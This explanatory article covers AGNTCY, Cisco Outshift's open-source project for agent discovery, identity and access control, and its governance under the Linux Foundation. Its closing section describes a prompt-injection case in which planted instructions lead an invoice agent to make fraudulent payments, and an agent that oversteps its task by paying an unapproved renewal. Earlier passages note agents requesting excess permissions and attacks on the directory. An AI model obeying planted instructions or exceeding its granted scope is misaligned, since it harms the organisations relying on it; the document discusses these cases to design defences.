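# AGNTCY: Cisco Outshift's open-source project for an Internet of Agents

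## How AGNTCY began and who governs it

AGNTCY is an open-source project that builds shared infrastructure for AI agents from different makers. Outshift, the incubator of the network-equipment company Cisco, started it in March 2025. That July, Cisco gave it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software. The software lets agents find one another, prove who issued them and exchange encrypted messages, and it lets operators monitor them. Outshift calls its goal the Internet of Agents, an open network in which agents from any vendor can work together.

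An agent, in this sense, is an AI model set up to pursue a task by taking actions, such as calling tools or asking other agents for help. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that divide a task and exchange messages to complete it. A company that builds all of its own agents can connect them however it likes, but problems arise when the agents have different owners.

In one example from Outshift by Cisco, an agent that models proteins works with automated laboratory robots to discover drugs. Suppose a biotech firm runs the modelling agent and an outside laboratory runs the agent that controls the robots. The firm's agent has no common index for finding laboratories that do this kind of work. If it gets an address some other way, it has no standard way to check that whatever responds there belongs to the laboratory. The agents also cannot exchange designs or results unless the two engineering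 teams have agreed on a message format and a route through each other's firewalls. The teams can solve these problems by hand, but the firm would have to repeat the work with each new laboratory.

Two open protocols already cover parts of the problem. MCP (Model Context Protocol), which Anthropic released in November 2024, lets an AI application use outside tools and data, such as a database of protein structures. A2A (Agent2Agent), which Google started, lets one agent pass tasks to another. Most of what AGNTCY now offers is built around these two protocols.

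A digital signature is a value computed from a document with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key's owner signed the document and that nobody has altered it since. An Internet-Draft is a working document posted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that standardises internet protocols. Posting a draft does not make it a standard, and it lapses after six months at most. AGNTCY's developers also post Internet-Drafts. Muscariello (2026) is the first author of one on messaging between agents, which expires in January 2027.

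### The launch and the original stack

Outshift by Cisco announced AGNTCY on 6 March 2025 with LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, and Galileo, which specialises in evaluating and monitoring them. In its launch post, Outshift named the three companies as core maintainers and Glean and LlamaIndex as contributors. The specifications came first, and Outshift promised the code for the end of the month.

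The case for the project rested on an analogy with the early internet. According to the post, developing agents without common infrastructure was like building the web without HTTP or DNS. The comparison is a natural one for a company that sells network equipment, and it assumes that agents whose owners don't know each other will interact a lot. Shamus McGillicuddy, an analyst at Enterprise Management Associates, was more guarded in TechTarget's *Big vendors back Linux Foundation agentic workflows project*, saying the project could help create such an open network "if you subscribe to the belief that such a thing will happen".

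When the first code appeared, Outshift by Cisco grouped the components by four phases in the life of multi-agent software: discover, compose, deploy and evaluate.

| Phase | Component | Purpose | Code at first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover | Open Agentic Schema Framework (OASF) | A standard format for describing an agent and its capabilities | Yes |
| Discover | Agent Directory | A decentralised service that holds those descriptions | Yes |
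| Compose | Agent Connect Protocol | Lets agents built with different frameworks call one another | Yes |
| Compose | Multi-agent toolkit | Ready-made helper agents, such as one that converts one agent's output into another's input | Two of the four agents named |
| Deploy | Agent Gateway | Carries messages, one to one or one to many | Yes |
| Deploy | Agent Workflow Server | Runs multi-agent software | Yes |
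| Deploy | Agent Manifest | Describes an agent so that any compatible platform can run it | No |
| Evaluate | Observability, evaluation and security frameworks | Record, score and police what agents do | No |

The whole evaluation phase was still a plan. In a later history of the project, Outshift by Cisco wrote that AGNTCY launched on GitHub "with complete code, specifications, and services", which is more than Outshift claimed at the time.

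Two of today's main parts are missing from the table. SLIM (Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging), the protocol that now carries messages between agents, does not appear under that name; Agent Gateway handled messaging then. There was also no separate identity system. Outshift described the directory as the source of truth for agents' identities and capabilities. By July 2025, both SLIM and identity had become prominent features.

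Outshift also changed its sales pitch. In March it wrote that each component would be useful as standalone software, and that the components would work better together. In July it wrote that a complete multi-agent system needs all of them and that "discovery without identity is useless".

### What became of the Agent Connect Protocol

The Agent Connect Protocol was the part of the original stack that did the actual talking between agents, and it is the part that has since dropped out of view. AGNTCY's *Agent Connect Protocol*, the documentation from 2025, sets out how one agent was to call another over the web:

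1. The caller searches a server for an agent by name and version and receives an identifier.
2. It fetches the agent's descriptor, a file that lists what the agent supports and which data formats it expects.
3. It starts a "run", meaning a single execution of the agent, and the server returns a run identifier with the status "pending".
4. It then checks back until the run ends, or holds the connection open, or leaves an address for the server to notify.
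5. If the agent needs something more, the run stops with an "interrupt", and the caller supplies the missing input to resume it.

The sample descriptor is for an agent that writes emails. It defines an interrupt for approving an email, which shows the caller the subject, body and recipients. The protocol also had "threads", which kept a conversation's state on the server between runs. Different agents could take turns on a thread if they used the same format for its state.

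Each agent chose from a list of permitted methods for authenticating callers, but the specification did not cover what a caller was allowed to do. It also did not set the format of inputs and outputs, which each agent defined in its descriptor. Two agents could therefore both follow the protocol and still be unable to use each other's data, which is presumably why the toolkit included an agent for converting between formats.

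Google released A2A in April 2025, a month after AGNTCY's launch. It addressed much the same need, a common way for one agent to hand work to another across frameworks. By the end of July, the Agent Connect Protocol no longer appeared among the core features listed in the Linux Foundation's announcement (2025). The announcement presented A2A and MCP as technologies that AGNTCY works with: its directories could list A2A agents and MCP servers, its development kits could make them observable, and SLIM could carry their messages.

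AGNTCY then archived its *Agent Workflow Server*, which exposed agents through the Agent Connect Protocol. According to the notice at the top of the repository, this happened on 11 April 2026, and the repository is now read-only. In May 2026 the six repositories pinned to the top of AGNTCY's GitHub page covered the directory, SLIM, identity and OASF, but not the older protocol. Neither page includes a reason for the change. A2A is the obvious reason given the timing, but that is an inference.

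In February 2026, AGNTCY (2026) presented SLIM as a transport layer for protocols like A2A. A2A defines what agents say to each other, and SLIM carries the messages. The project's sample application, a set of demonstrations about a fictitious coffee company, also uses A2A over SLIM. In the release of 6 November 2026, AGNTCY moved two of the demonstrations to version 1 of A2A and left another on version 0.3.

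Older material on AGNTCY can be confusing because IBM's Agent Communication Protocol shares the initials ACP with AGNTCY's own protocol. The developers of IBM's protocol merged it into A2A, and LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's AI branch, reported that IBM's BeeAI platform had switched from ACP to A2A. Statements that "ACP joined A2A" refer to IBM's protocol.

AGNTCY still overlaps somewhat with A2A, as TechTarget noted at the time of the donation, but it covers more layers of the network. Ian Beaver, chief data scientist at Verint, a contact-centre company and prospective user, told TechTarget that MCP had at first been "kind of useless to us in some ways", because Verint could not expose all its data to an agent without regard to who was asking. So his engineers wrote their own interfaces to enforce permissions. He thought AGNTCY was more promising than MCP or A2A for managing identity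 and access.

### The donation to the Linux Foundation

On 29 July 2025 the Linux Foundation announced that it had accepted AGNTCY as a project, with five "formative members": Cisco, Dell Technologies, Google Cloud, Oracle and Red Hat. Techzine's *Cisco donates AGNTCY to Linux Foundation* lists Galileo as a sixth. Google had donated A2A to the same foundation on 23 June.

Copies of the press release give different numbers of supporting companies. The Linux Foundation's own site has "more than 65", while the otherwise matching text in BigDATAwire's *Linux Foundation Welcomes AGNTCY to Tackle AI Agent Fragmentation* (2025) has "more than 75". Outshift also used 75 that day. Neither version explains the difference. "Supporting" is also a loose term that could include companies that wrote no code.

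Foundation ownership appeals to companies like Dell or Oracle because it lets them avoid building on something a competitor owns. Outshift said that the Linux Foundation would take ownership of all components and that the community would make the technical decisions. The three existing working groups (core, identity, and observability and evaluation) were to continue under the new structure. Legally, AGNTCY is now a series of LF Projects, LLC, the company through which the Linux Foundation holds many of its projects.

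A steering committee sets AGNTCY's technical direction. In May 2026 it had seven members: Luca Muscariello, John Parello and Marcelo Yannuzi from Cisco, and one person each from Dell, Google Cloud, Oracle and Red Hat. If each member has one vote, Cisco needs one vote from another company for a majority. LangChain and Galileo, which were core maintainers at the launch, have no seat. AGNTCY's supporters page lists them among the ordinary members and contributors.

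Committee seats are a poor guide to who does the work. Cisco appears to do the specification work, since Cisco's Luca Muscariello, a committee member, is the first author of the July 2026 messaging draft. But Cisco was not the only company writing the code. Galileo's co-founder Yash Sheth said at the time of the donation that his company had been building the evaluation and observability components "from day one". The donation transferred ownership but did not necessarily change who wrote the software.

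Outshift's own figures for 2026 are nearly 150 members and six working groups. The supporters' page shows only the five firms on the steering committee and 80 other names, including Outshift, which is itself part of Cisco. Outshift may be counting organisations that the page leaves out, or the page may be out of date. The longer list has not been published, so outsiders can confirm only about 85 members.

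AGNTCY has close personnel ties to A2A. Cisco has a seat on A2A's steering committee, and Google Cloud has one on AGNTCY's. Todd Segal, Google's representative on AGNTCY's committee in May 2026, co-led the initial development of A2A and has also sat on A2A's committee. A Cisco spokesperson told TechTarget in 2025 that the cross-membership was meant to align the two projects more deeply. Google did not answer TechTarget's question about how that would happen.

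### AGNTCY and the Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation formed the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) in December 2025 as a home for open agent projects. According to Outshift's history of the project, AGNTCY became "a foundational component" of the AAIF that month, alongside MCP and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving instructions to coding agents.

The AAIF's own publications do not support this. The founding announcement from the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), dated 9 December, lists three projects: MCP, AGENTS.md and goose, an agent framework from the payments company Block. It does not mention AGNTCY, and it lists Cisco only as a Gold member, a tier of corporate membership.

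AGNTCY did not join the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) later either. In October 2026 the foundation's *Projects* page listed ten projects: Agent Router, Agent Skills, A2A, AGENTS.md, agentgateway, goose, MCP, Open Responses, OpenEnv and OpenSandbox. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) named the same ten on 22 October, when it described its growth from three projects. The mistaken claim that the AAIF hosts AGNTCY may have arisen because both are under the Linux Foundation and Cisco belongs to both.

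The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) runs conferences called AGNTCon + MCPCon, a name easily confused with AGNTCY. These are the AAIF's own events and aren't evidence of AGNTCY's status. AGNTCY appears in the foundation's site index in the summary of a blog post on discovery, which lists it with AI Catalog, DNS and A2A among efforts to help agents find each other.

At the time of the donation, Google Cloud's Rao Surapaneni welcomed the prospect of AGNTCY and A2A being governed side by side. During 2026, A2A joined MCP in the AAIF. AGNTCY remains outside the AAIF, though it and A2A still share a parent organization.

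Rob Strechay, an analyst at TheCube Research, told TechTarget in 2025 that he hoped the Linux Foundation would "pick a winner" among the overlapping standards. The foundation has since continued to add candidates, including Agent Name Service, another project for agent identity and discovery.

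## How the directory finds agents and checks their records

AGNTCY's Agent Directory Service (ADS) helps agents find each other. A publisher, such as the laboratory in the drug-discovery example, writes a description of its agent and stores it on a server of its choice. Other organisations' software can then search by skill across all the servers in the network, and no single company keeps the master list. Muscariello, Pandey and Polic (2025), all of Cisco, set out the design in *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service*. The current specification is an Internet-Draft, *Agent Directory Service*, which Muscariello and Polic (2026) revised in November 2026.

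### What a record contains

Publishers describe their agents in the Open Agentic Schema Framework (OASF), AGNTCY's standard format. An OASF record has fields for the agent's name, version, authors and skills. The publisher picks the skills from a fixed tree of categories. Jimenez, Feng and colleagues at Ericsson report 15 top-level categories with more than 100 specific skills under them in *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (2026). A record can also list domains, such as healthcare or finance, and locators, which are addresses where clients can reach the agent or download it. Modules hold material in other formats, such as the card that an A2A agent publishes about itself.

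Because the skill tree is fixed, two publishers who would describe the same ability in different words have to choose the same label, but nobody can search for a skill that the tree lacks. In June 2026, AGNTCY published a sample record for a weather agent whose only listed skill is "contextual comprehension", a branch of language understanding. The word "weather" appears in its name and free-text description, but the ADS design does not index free text, so a client searching for forecasts by skill would miss it.

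### How a publisher adds a record

Publication takes up to four steps:

1. The publisher's software puts the record into a standard layout and computes its content identifier (CID), an address derived from the record's contents. Changing a single character produces a different CID.
2. The software uploads the record to a container registry, the kind of server on which companies already store packaged software.
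3. The publisher can sign the record.
4. The software announces the record's skills and location to a distributed hash table, a lookup table that many computers hold in pieces.

Reusing container registries saves companies a lot of work because they can apply the access controls and caches they already have. A publisher that wants only its own staff to find an agent can skip the announcement.

ADS uses Sigstore for signing, an open-source system that spares publishers from guarding a long-lived secret key. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one at GitHub or Google. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for only minutes, that ties the account to a new signing key. It also enters the signature in a public log that nobody can edit without leaving a trace. The signature sits in a separate file that points to the record, so an auditor can add another signature later without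 changing the record or its CID.

CIDs are awkward as names because every update to a record creates a new one. In its February announcement of ADS version 1.0, AGNTCY (2026) described a second kind of name for people to use. A publisher can link a name such as example.org/my-agent to a CID, and clients can check the link through the domain.

The distributed hash table follows a design called Kademlia, which the file-sharing network IPFS also uses. Every computer and every entry has a number, and each computer stores the entries whose numbers are closest to its own. If a computer receives a query for an entry it doesn't hold, it replies with the addresses of computers whose numbers are closer to the entry's. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so a search among a thousand computers takes about ten steps.

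### The two-step lookup

A client first looks up a skill to get the CIDs of all the records that claim it, then looks up each CID to find which servers hold a copy. After downloading a record, the client recomputes the CID to check that the contents are correct.

Muscariello and colleagues separated skill lists from record locations, instead of saving a step by mapping skills straight to servers, because records change servers more often than agents change skills. If a hospital copies a popular record to a server closer to its users, only the entry for that record's location has to change. The separation also helps when a server fails, because clients can still see which agents match and try another copy.

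The paper works through a query for an agent that can write abstractive summaries (summaries in its own words), works in healthcare, streams its output and has passed a safety evaluation. The client fetches a list of CIDs for each condition and keeps those that appear on every list. For a skill s, domains d₁ to dₘ and features f₁ to fₙ, the set of matches C is:

C = P(s) ∩ P(d₁) ∩ … ∩ P(dₘ) ∩ P(f₁) ∩ … ∩ P(fₙ)

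P(x) is the list of records for condition x, and ∩ means "on both lists". The lists below are made up, and r1 to r9 stand for CIDs.

| Condition | Records on the list (invented) |
|---|---|
| Skill: abstractive summarization | r1, r2, r3, r4, r5, r6 |
| Domain: healthcare | r2, r3, r5, r9 |
| Feature: streaming output | r1, r2, r3, r4, r7, r8, r9 |
| Feature: safety evaluation passed | r3, r4, r8 |

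The client begins with the shortest lists to keep the intermediate results small. The safety and healthcare lists have only r3 in common. Since r3 is also on the other two lists, it is the answer.

Every query must include a skill. The system rejects a query for healthcare alone because it could return a large part of the directory. When several records match, their order is unspecified, and Muscariello and colleagues leave ranking to future work. The example is also slightly out of date, because under the November 2026 draft the software extracts skills, domains and modules from each record, with no separate category for features. A client would probably have to check for streaming and the safety evaluation in the records it downloads.

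### Which defences are compulsory

The paper covers a range of attacks on the directory, but many of the defences are optional or don't exist yet.

| Attack | Defence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a record | The client recomputes the CID and rejects a mismatch | Required |
| Forging a publisher's signature | Short-lived certificates and a public log | Optional, though a client can insist on them |
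| Flooding the index with fake entries | Whoever announces an entry must host a matching record | Part of the design; rate limits and deposits are possible later additions |
| Serving an out-of-date index | The client checks a sequence number | Optional |
| Overloading the system with broad queries | Every query must include a skill | Required |
| Reading sensitive evaluation results | Encryption of the attached results | Future work |

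The check against tampering is the strongest of these because it works even if the server is untrusted. But it proves only that the client received the record it requested. Muscariello and Polic acknowledge in the draft that a CID alone doesn't establish who published a record or whether to trust it.

Signatures fill part of that gap, but their security depends on the publisher's login. An attacker who takes over a laboratory's GitHub account can sign records as the laboratory, and the signatures will be valid. The laboratory may notice these signatures in the public log.

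Fake entries are harder to stop. The hosting rule prevents an attacker from announcing records that don't exist, but not from hosting a thousand well-formed records that all claim the same skill. Rate limits would make this more difficult. The paper's summary table lists them as a control, but its text describes them as a possible future measure.

Muscariello and colleagues also assume that the computers holding the lookup table are "honest-but-curious", meaning that they follow the rules even if they snoop. A computer that withholds an entry breaks this assumption, and the client can't detect the omission by checking hashes. Closed networks are less exposed because AGNTCY lets each organisation choose which outside directory servers may connect to its own.

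A publisher removes an agent from a skill list by issuing a new, shorter list. An attacker can bring the agent back by continuing to serve the old list. Clients that check sequence numbers will catch this, but the design doesn't require the check.

### Filters that lapse

A second problem comes from the design itself. When the table has no entry for a domain, Muscariello and colleagues have the client search without that restriction. They describe this as degrading gracefully, and it does keep searches working when part of the network is down. But if the healthcare list in the example goes missing, the client combines the other three lists and gets both r3 and r4. The extra agent, r4, might summarise legal contracts. The paper doesn't require the software to warn anyone that it dropped the filter.

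Read literally, the rule also applies if someone misspells a domain or asks for one in which nobody has registered an agent. In the second case, the client should get no matches but would instead get every agent that meets the other conditions. The paper gives the rule only for domains. If the rule also covers features, losing the safety list would add r2 to the results, although r2 has not passed the evaluation.

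When a search finds nothing, clients may also offer near misses by dropping conditions, starting with the one that has the longest list of matching agents. The length of that list has little to do with how much the condition matters. If most agents in a directory had passed the safety evaluation, the requirement to pass it could be dropped first.

The missing-index problem is easy to fix because each record lists its own domains. A client can check them after the download and discard r4, but developers have to know that they need this check.

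### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature identifies the account or key behind a record, but it doesn't show that the agent has the listed skills or is safe to use. Publishers fill in the skills themselves, and the design includes no test before a record enters the directory, so a fraudster can publish a false record with a valid signature.

Muscariello and colleagues address this by letting third-party evaluators test an agent, sign the results and attach them to its record. Each client then applies its own policy, such as accepting only agents from certain publishers with scores above a threshold. This makes sense because a bank needs more assurance than a hobbyist. But someone has to pay for the tests, and clients have to decide which evaluators to trust. The paper leaves richer evaluation metrics and trust signals to future work. One sample record in the November 2026 draft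 has an accuracy score of 0.94 and an overall rating of 4.2, with no indication of who measured them.

The CID covers only the agent's description, so the software behind it can change while the record stays the same. A sample locator in the draft points to the "latest" version of a package, which the publisher can replace at any time. An evaluation attached to a record with that locator could then describe software that nobody runs any more.

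Much therefore depends on how carefully developers write their clients. In AGNTCY's sample application from June 2026, the client goes through the results in order and sends the task to the first agent that passes the signature check and completes the call. If a further check on the publisher's identity fails, the program prints a warning and continues. AGNTCY notes that it simplified the code for the post, but the sample doesn't compare the agent's skills with the task.

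### Performance

The ADS paper reports no experiments. Muscariello and colleagues aim for search time to grow more slowly than the number of records. They break search time into parts, from table lookups to the final download, but give no timings for any of them. They write that compression often shrinks the index lists by more than five to one, but they don't name a data set or describe a test.

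The paper's rule for when to copy a record to a closer server is also hard to apply. Copying pays off when

F(Lₒ − Lᵣ) > kBCₜ

where F is how often clients request the record, Lₒ and Lᵣ are the delays from the original server and from the copy, B is the record's size and Cₜ is the cost of transferring a byte. The left side measures time saved and the right side measures money. The constant k therefore has to put a price on delay, although the authors explain it only as the number of queries over which to break even.

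When version 1.0 came out, AGNTCY wrote that the system scales to thousands of servers and millions of records, again without giving measurements. AGNTCY offers a public ADS server for experiments, but it is read-only, so outsiders can't use it to test publishing records.

*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes another agent directory, modelled on DNS, the system that turns names such as example.org into network addresses. In the designers' own tests, their prototype took 25 milliseconds on average to find an agent and handled more than 29,000 searches per second. There are no ADS figures to compare with these.

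### Rival directories

Two other projects focus on finding agents by name rather than by skill. NANDA is a group of proposals by Ramesh Raskar and colleagues for an index of agents, and the Agent Name Service is a directory. Both borrow from DNS and are most useful when a client is looking for a specific agent. Muscariello and colleagues see NANDA as a complement to ADS because it could turn a name into a CID.

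Jimenez and colleagues call ADS the most complete federated directory in their survey. The lead author has designed a competing directory, which makes the praise more convincing. The researchers also point out that no other discovery system has adopted OASF. They leave the trust entry for ADS blank in their comparison table, which seems harsh because ADS supports Sigstore, though publishers can choose not to sign.

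AI Catalog is a simple format for listing AI resources of any kind. In *The Missing Layer in AI Interoperability*, Jones (2026), a vice-president of the Agentic AI Foundation, describes it as a thin layer above existing registries. Each entry has an identifier, a type, and either the resource's own description or a link to it. MCP servers and A2A agents keep their existing formats, so not everyone has to adopt a format like OASF. Publishers can add a Trust Manifest, which holds signatures and information about the resource's origin.

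Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), a specification released in June 2026, adds a way to search these catalogs. Microsoft developed it with Google, Nvidia, Cisco and others. A company puts a catalog file at a fixed address on its own website, and search services index the files. An agent can send a search service a request in ordinary language, such as "book me a flight to Tokyo". Jennifer Marsman, an engineer at Microsoft, wrote that there will be many such services, each with its own index and ranking (quoted in InfoQ, 2026).

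Few companies had published catalogs by the end of July. API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026) reports checking 37,751 reachable domains, drawn mostly from a list of companies that offer programming interfaces. Nine had published a catalog, and none of the nine fully conformed to the specifications. But companies that build agents or tools had started to use ARD. According to InfoQ, GitHub built it into Copilot's Agent Finder, and Hugging Face built it into its Discover Tool. In September, Southern (2026) reported in *Google Lighthouse Adds Audit For AI Agent Resource Discovery* that Google had added an ARD check to Lighthouse, its tool for auditing websites. The check is due to reach Chrome's developer tools, where many more website owners will see it.

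AGNTCY argues that ADS can serve as the layer beneath both AI Catalog and ARD. Under ARD, a search service can pass a query on to other services, but the specification leaves the routing to whoever builds the service. The ADS lookup table could handle that routing, and ADS 1.5 can already present OASF records as catalog entries. A publisher could then add a record once and reach ARD clients as well. But a company can also run an ARD search service on an ordinary central database, so ARD could succeed without ADS.

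AGNTCY's June post called ADS a reference implementation of ARD, but listed the ARD search endpoint among the features still to come. At that point, ranked search was available only through the directory's MCP server. Search is the only endpoint that every ARD service must have. ADS did offer a list of agents, which is optional under the *ARD Specification*. API Evangelist also found that Cisco's reference implementation, presumably ADS, failed ARD's own conformance test. In the November 2026 draft, Muscariello and Polic describe four web operations for reading catalogs and records, which still do not include ARD's search endpoint.

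## How agents prove their identity and receive permissions

A signature in the directory shows which account published a record. When an agent asks to do something, whoever receives the request also needs to know whose agent it is and what it may do. AGNTCY has a separate identity system for this, which issues credentials to agents, MCP servers and multi-agent systems and lets administrators set rules for what each may do.

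### Why employee access systems fit agents badly

Most companies assign permissions by role, so that a finance manager can open the budget and a recruiter can open candidates' files. Outshift by Cisco shows the problem this causes for agents with the example of one that has to order a laptop for a new employee. If the agent uses the new employee's account, it can't place the order, because new employees can't see the budget. If it takes on the finance manager's role, it can place the order, but it can also read payroll data and confidential forecasts. Afterwards it may be unclear whether the employee, the manager or the agent made the purchase.

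A company could create a special role for laptop orders, which would probably be enough for an agent with one fixed job, but many agents don't have a fixed job. AGNTCY's August 2026 post *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* points out that agents may exist only for a single task, change roles with the context, and act without a person vouching for each step.

OAuth, the usual standard for letting one program act on a user's behalf, has a related weakness. An authorization server gives the program a token with a list of permissions, called scopes. The server receives the agent's request for scopes, but not the task the user gave the agent. As *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) describes, an agent can therefore request more scopes than it needs, by mistake or on purpose, and the server will grant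 them as long as they are on the agent's allowed list.

### Identifiers, metadata and badges

In the drug-discovery example, the outside laboratory's agent would have one identifier, which leads to one ResolverMetadata object and one or more Agent Badges. The ResolverMetadata object is a small file that a client uses to find the public key for checking the agent's credentials. A badge is a verifiable credential, which is an issuer's digitally signed statement about a subject, in a format standardised by the web standards body W3C. It contains the agent's identifier, the issuer, a start date and the agent's full description, which can be an OASF record or an A2A card.

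AGNTCY's *Architecture Diagrams* set out how the laboratory would issue a badge:

1. The laboratory gets an identifier for the agent, for example from the system that manages its employees' logins.
2. It writes the agent's description and includes the identifier.
3. It signs the description with a private key that it keeps in its own vault.
4. It packs the description, the signature and some further details into a badge, and creates the ResolverMetadata object.
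5. It publishes both on an Identity Node, a server where others can look them up.

To check the badge, the biotech firm's software takes the identifier from the agent's directory record and looks it up on the Identity Node. The node returns the badge and the ResolverMetadata, and the software uses the public key to check the signature. If anyone has altered the description, the check fails.

The client has to trust the Identity Node to some extent. In AGNTCY's example for A2A agents, the public key can come from the same node as the badge, so a dishonest operator could replace both with a matching pair. The directory protects better against tampering, because a client can detect an altered record even on an untrusted server.

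An MCP server gets the same kind of badge, but the description covers the server and its tools. In AGNTCY's *MCP Server Badge Example*, these badges are at a fixed web address on the node, so an agent can check one before it connects. The same address may hold several badges because developers issue a new one for each version or patch. According to AGNTCY's *Definitions*, the same code needs separate badges even if the only difference is that one copy is a container image and the other is a Python package. The August post describes exactly one badge per identifier, but AGNTCY's *Identity* documentation allows several, which fits the versioning rule better.

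Changes to an MCP server's tools also require a new badge, because the permission system reads the list of tools from the badge and an administrator can't write a rule for a tool that is missing from it. Jean Diaconu, the Cisco engineer who leads the identity software, explained this at a W3C community group meeting in October 2025 (W3C CCG, *CCG Atlantic Weekly 2025-10-21*, 2025). Diaconu also showed that anyone can check on the platform whether a badge is still active. Clients need this check because the signature on a revoked badge remains mathematically valid.

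### Who vouches for the agent

A badge's issuer is the company's own account domain at its identity provider, the service that manages its logins, so the laboratory vouches for its own agent. A fraudster with an account at the same provider could vouch for an agent in the same way, and the badge would pass the check. AGNTCY acknowledges that a valid badge shows where the agent came from, and that trusting the issuer is a separate decision. The biotech firm still has to know which domain belongs to the laboratory it meant to hire.

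By August 2026, AGNTCY's service could connect to Duo, Microsoft Entra ID, Okta, Ory and Ping, which is convenient for companies that already use them. The service creates a separate OAuth registration for each agent, so agents don't have to share credentials.

This works well inside one company. Between companies, someone has to register each agent with each partner and exchange a secret, so a company with 20 agents and 30 partners would need 600 registrations. An Internet-Draft called Client ID Metadata Documents would remove this step by letting an agent use a web address as its OAuth identity. The partner's server fetches the agent's public key from that address. The July 2026 version of MCP's authorization rules recommends this method when the agent isn't already registered.

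Decentralized identifiers (DIDs) would reduce the dependence on identity providers. *Decentralized Identifier Resolution (DID Resolution) v0.3* (Sabadello and Zagidulin, 2025) describes them as fully under their controller's control and independent of any central registry. With DIDs, a laboratory could switch from Okta to Duo and keep its agents' identifiers. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) says verifiable credentials can also record delegation, such as a scientist authorising an agent to place orders. In that model, the agent ideally stores its own credentials and shows them only on demand, whereas AGNTCY publishes badges for anyone to fetch.

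AGNTCY accepts DIDs, but in October 2025 its developers had not yet built decentralized networks for publishing and resolving identities. The slides for the W3C talk, *AGNTCY* (Yannuzzi, Diaconu and Muyal, 2025), marked these networks as "NA yet", and Marcelo Yannuzzi told the meeting that the service was centralized for the moment. The August 2026 post mentions AGNTCY's own DID method but doesn't describe a working network of nodes behind it.

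### Booking leave for Monday

Task-based access control (TBAC) is AGNTCY's method for deciding what an agent may do. *Trustworthy Identity and Access Control for Agentic AI* (Yannuzzi, 2026) gives the example of an employee who tells an agent, "Set me on PTO next Monday" (paid time off). The agent reaches the company's personnel system through an MCP server with three tools. One books a day off, one sets a day of on-call duty, and one approves an employee's monthly timesheet. Only the first tool is relevant to the request.

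In Cisco's design, a trusted program captures the employee's words and passes them to the authorization server, which can compare them with the permissions the agent requests. The server grants access to the leave tool and refuses access to the other two. The employee confirms the exact date through a second login factor, and the permission can expire after one use.

The hard part is working out which tools a sentence calls for. El Helou and colleagues tested two methods:

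- A language model writes a description of the ideal tool for the task, and the software compares it with the descriptions of all available tools. The agent gets the tool it requested only if that tool is the closest match and is similar enough.
- A language model receives the task and the requested tool, and judges whether the tool is suitable.

The first method evaluates each tool separately, so it poorly suits tasks that need several tools together. The experiments also showed the limits of automatic matching in general as the number of necessary scopes grew. Granting too few permissions is also a problem, because the agent then can't finish its work. Both methods rely on a tool's description, so neither would detect that the agent had booked Tuesday instead of Monday. In Yannuzzi's example, the employee would have to catch that mistake when confirming the date.

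### What AGNTCY enforces today

The released software is simpler. An administrator selects an agent, lists tools by name and chooses "Allow" or "Deny", according to AGNTCY's *Creating Policies for Agentic Services*. A third setting, "Needs Approval", stops the call and sends a notification to a registered device. The system checks the rules at every call, so a change can take effect at the next one, even if the agent's token has not expired.

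In the W3C demonstration, a financial assistant could look up exchange rates but could not trade currency. A second agent was allowed to trade.

The August post calls such rules standing authority. In the leave example, an administrator could allow the first tool and deny the other two, which would give the right result for that request. But the agent could also book leave when nobody had asked it to. If the company wanted the same agent to manage on-call duty, the administrator would have to allow that tool as well, and the rule would permit a call whether or not it served the employee's request. Requiring approval would help, but every call would then trigger a prompt.

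A task-bound permission would expire when the task ends. AGNTCY has published a sample that lists the person who approved it, the agents involved, the task's identifier, the action ("restart") and the service to restart. But AGNTCY says its identity system doesn't issue such permissions yet, and a working group is still writing the specification. Outshift uses TBAC to mean tool, transaction and task-based access control, and so far only the tool part is in use.

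### What A2A leaves to implementers

The missing format matters most when several agents share the work. In AGNTCY's example, an engineer asks an agent to find out why an online checkout has become slow, and to fix it if that is safe. This agent, the orchestrator, passes the job to a specialist agent, which discovers that it needs to restart the payment service.

Under version 1.0 of A2A, the specialist can pause its task and report that it needs authorization. The orchestrator can then pause its own task and pass the request on to the engineer. A2A deliberately leaves open what the engineer's approval covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. Those rules have to come from the agent's developers, the credential's issuer or an extension to A2A. Under the current draft of A2A, agents must not treat the pause as permission, or assume that a credential they obtain this way covers later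 messages in the same task.

Another gap comes earlier in AGNTCY's example, where nothing checks the orchestrator's request until the specialist calls an infrastructure tool. A call to an MCP server names the tool, so a rule about that tool is easy to apply, but an A2A message has no field for the skill that the caller wants to use. The specialist receives free text, such as "Restart payments-api in production", and has to infer the operation, so a rule that looks for a tool's name has nothing to match.

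AGNTCY proposes that callers declare the intended operation in a separate field. The declaration could only narrow the caller's existing permissions, since otherwise an agent could grant itself new ones. The specialist would have to compare the declaration with the actual work, in case the caller declared something harmless but asked for something else in the text of the request. Developers still have to connect AGNTCY's approval prompts to A2A's pause.

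Even then, no server could check whether a restart complied with an instruction to fix the checkout "if that's safe". AGNTCY concedes that the objective can only help the person who decides. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the unsolved problem is turning a request in ordinary language into limits that software can enforce. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to transfer a quarter of a bank balance. The right amount depends on the balance, so no fixed scope can express it.

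Enforcing limits that somebody has already written is easier. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), researchers specified the permitted actions for each task themselves. Their strictest kind of token, which works only with a matching private key, passed all eight planned checks, which included attempts to use a stolen token and to exceed the permitted action.

### When a genuine agent does harm

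A badge establishes the origin and integrity of an agent's description, but the agent can still be manipulated. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) describes an invoice agent with broad access to financial systems. An attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent alters supplier records and starts fraudulent payments. Checking its badge would not prevent this, because it is the genuine agent.

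An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker's involvement. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* describes an agent that is assigned to process an approved invoice and comes across a subscription renewal. The agent may infer that the renewal is part of the job and try to pay for it.

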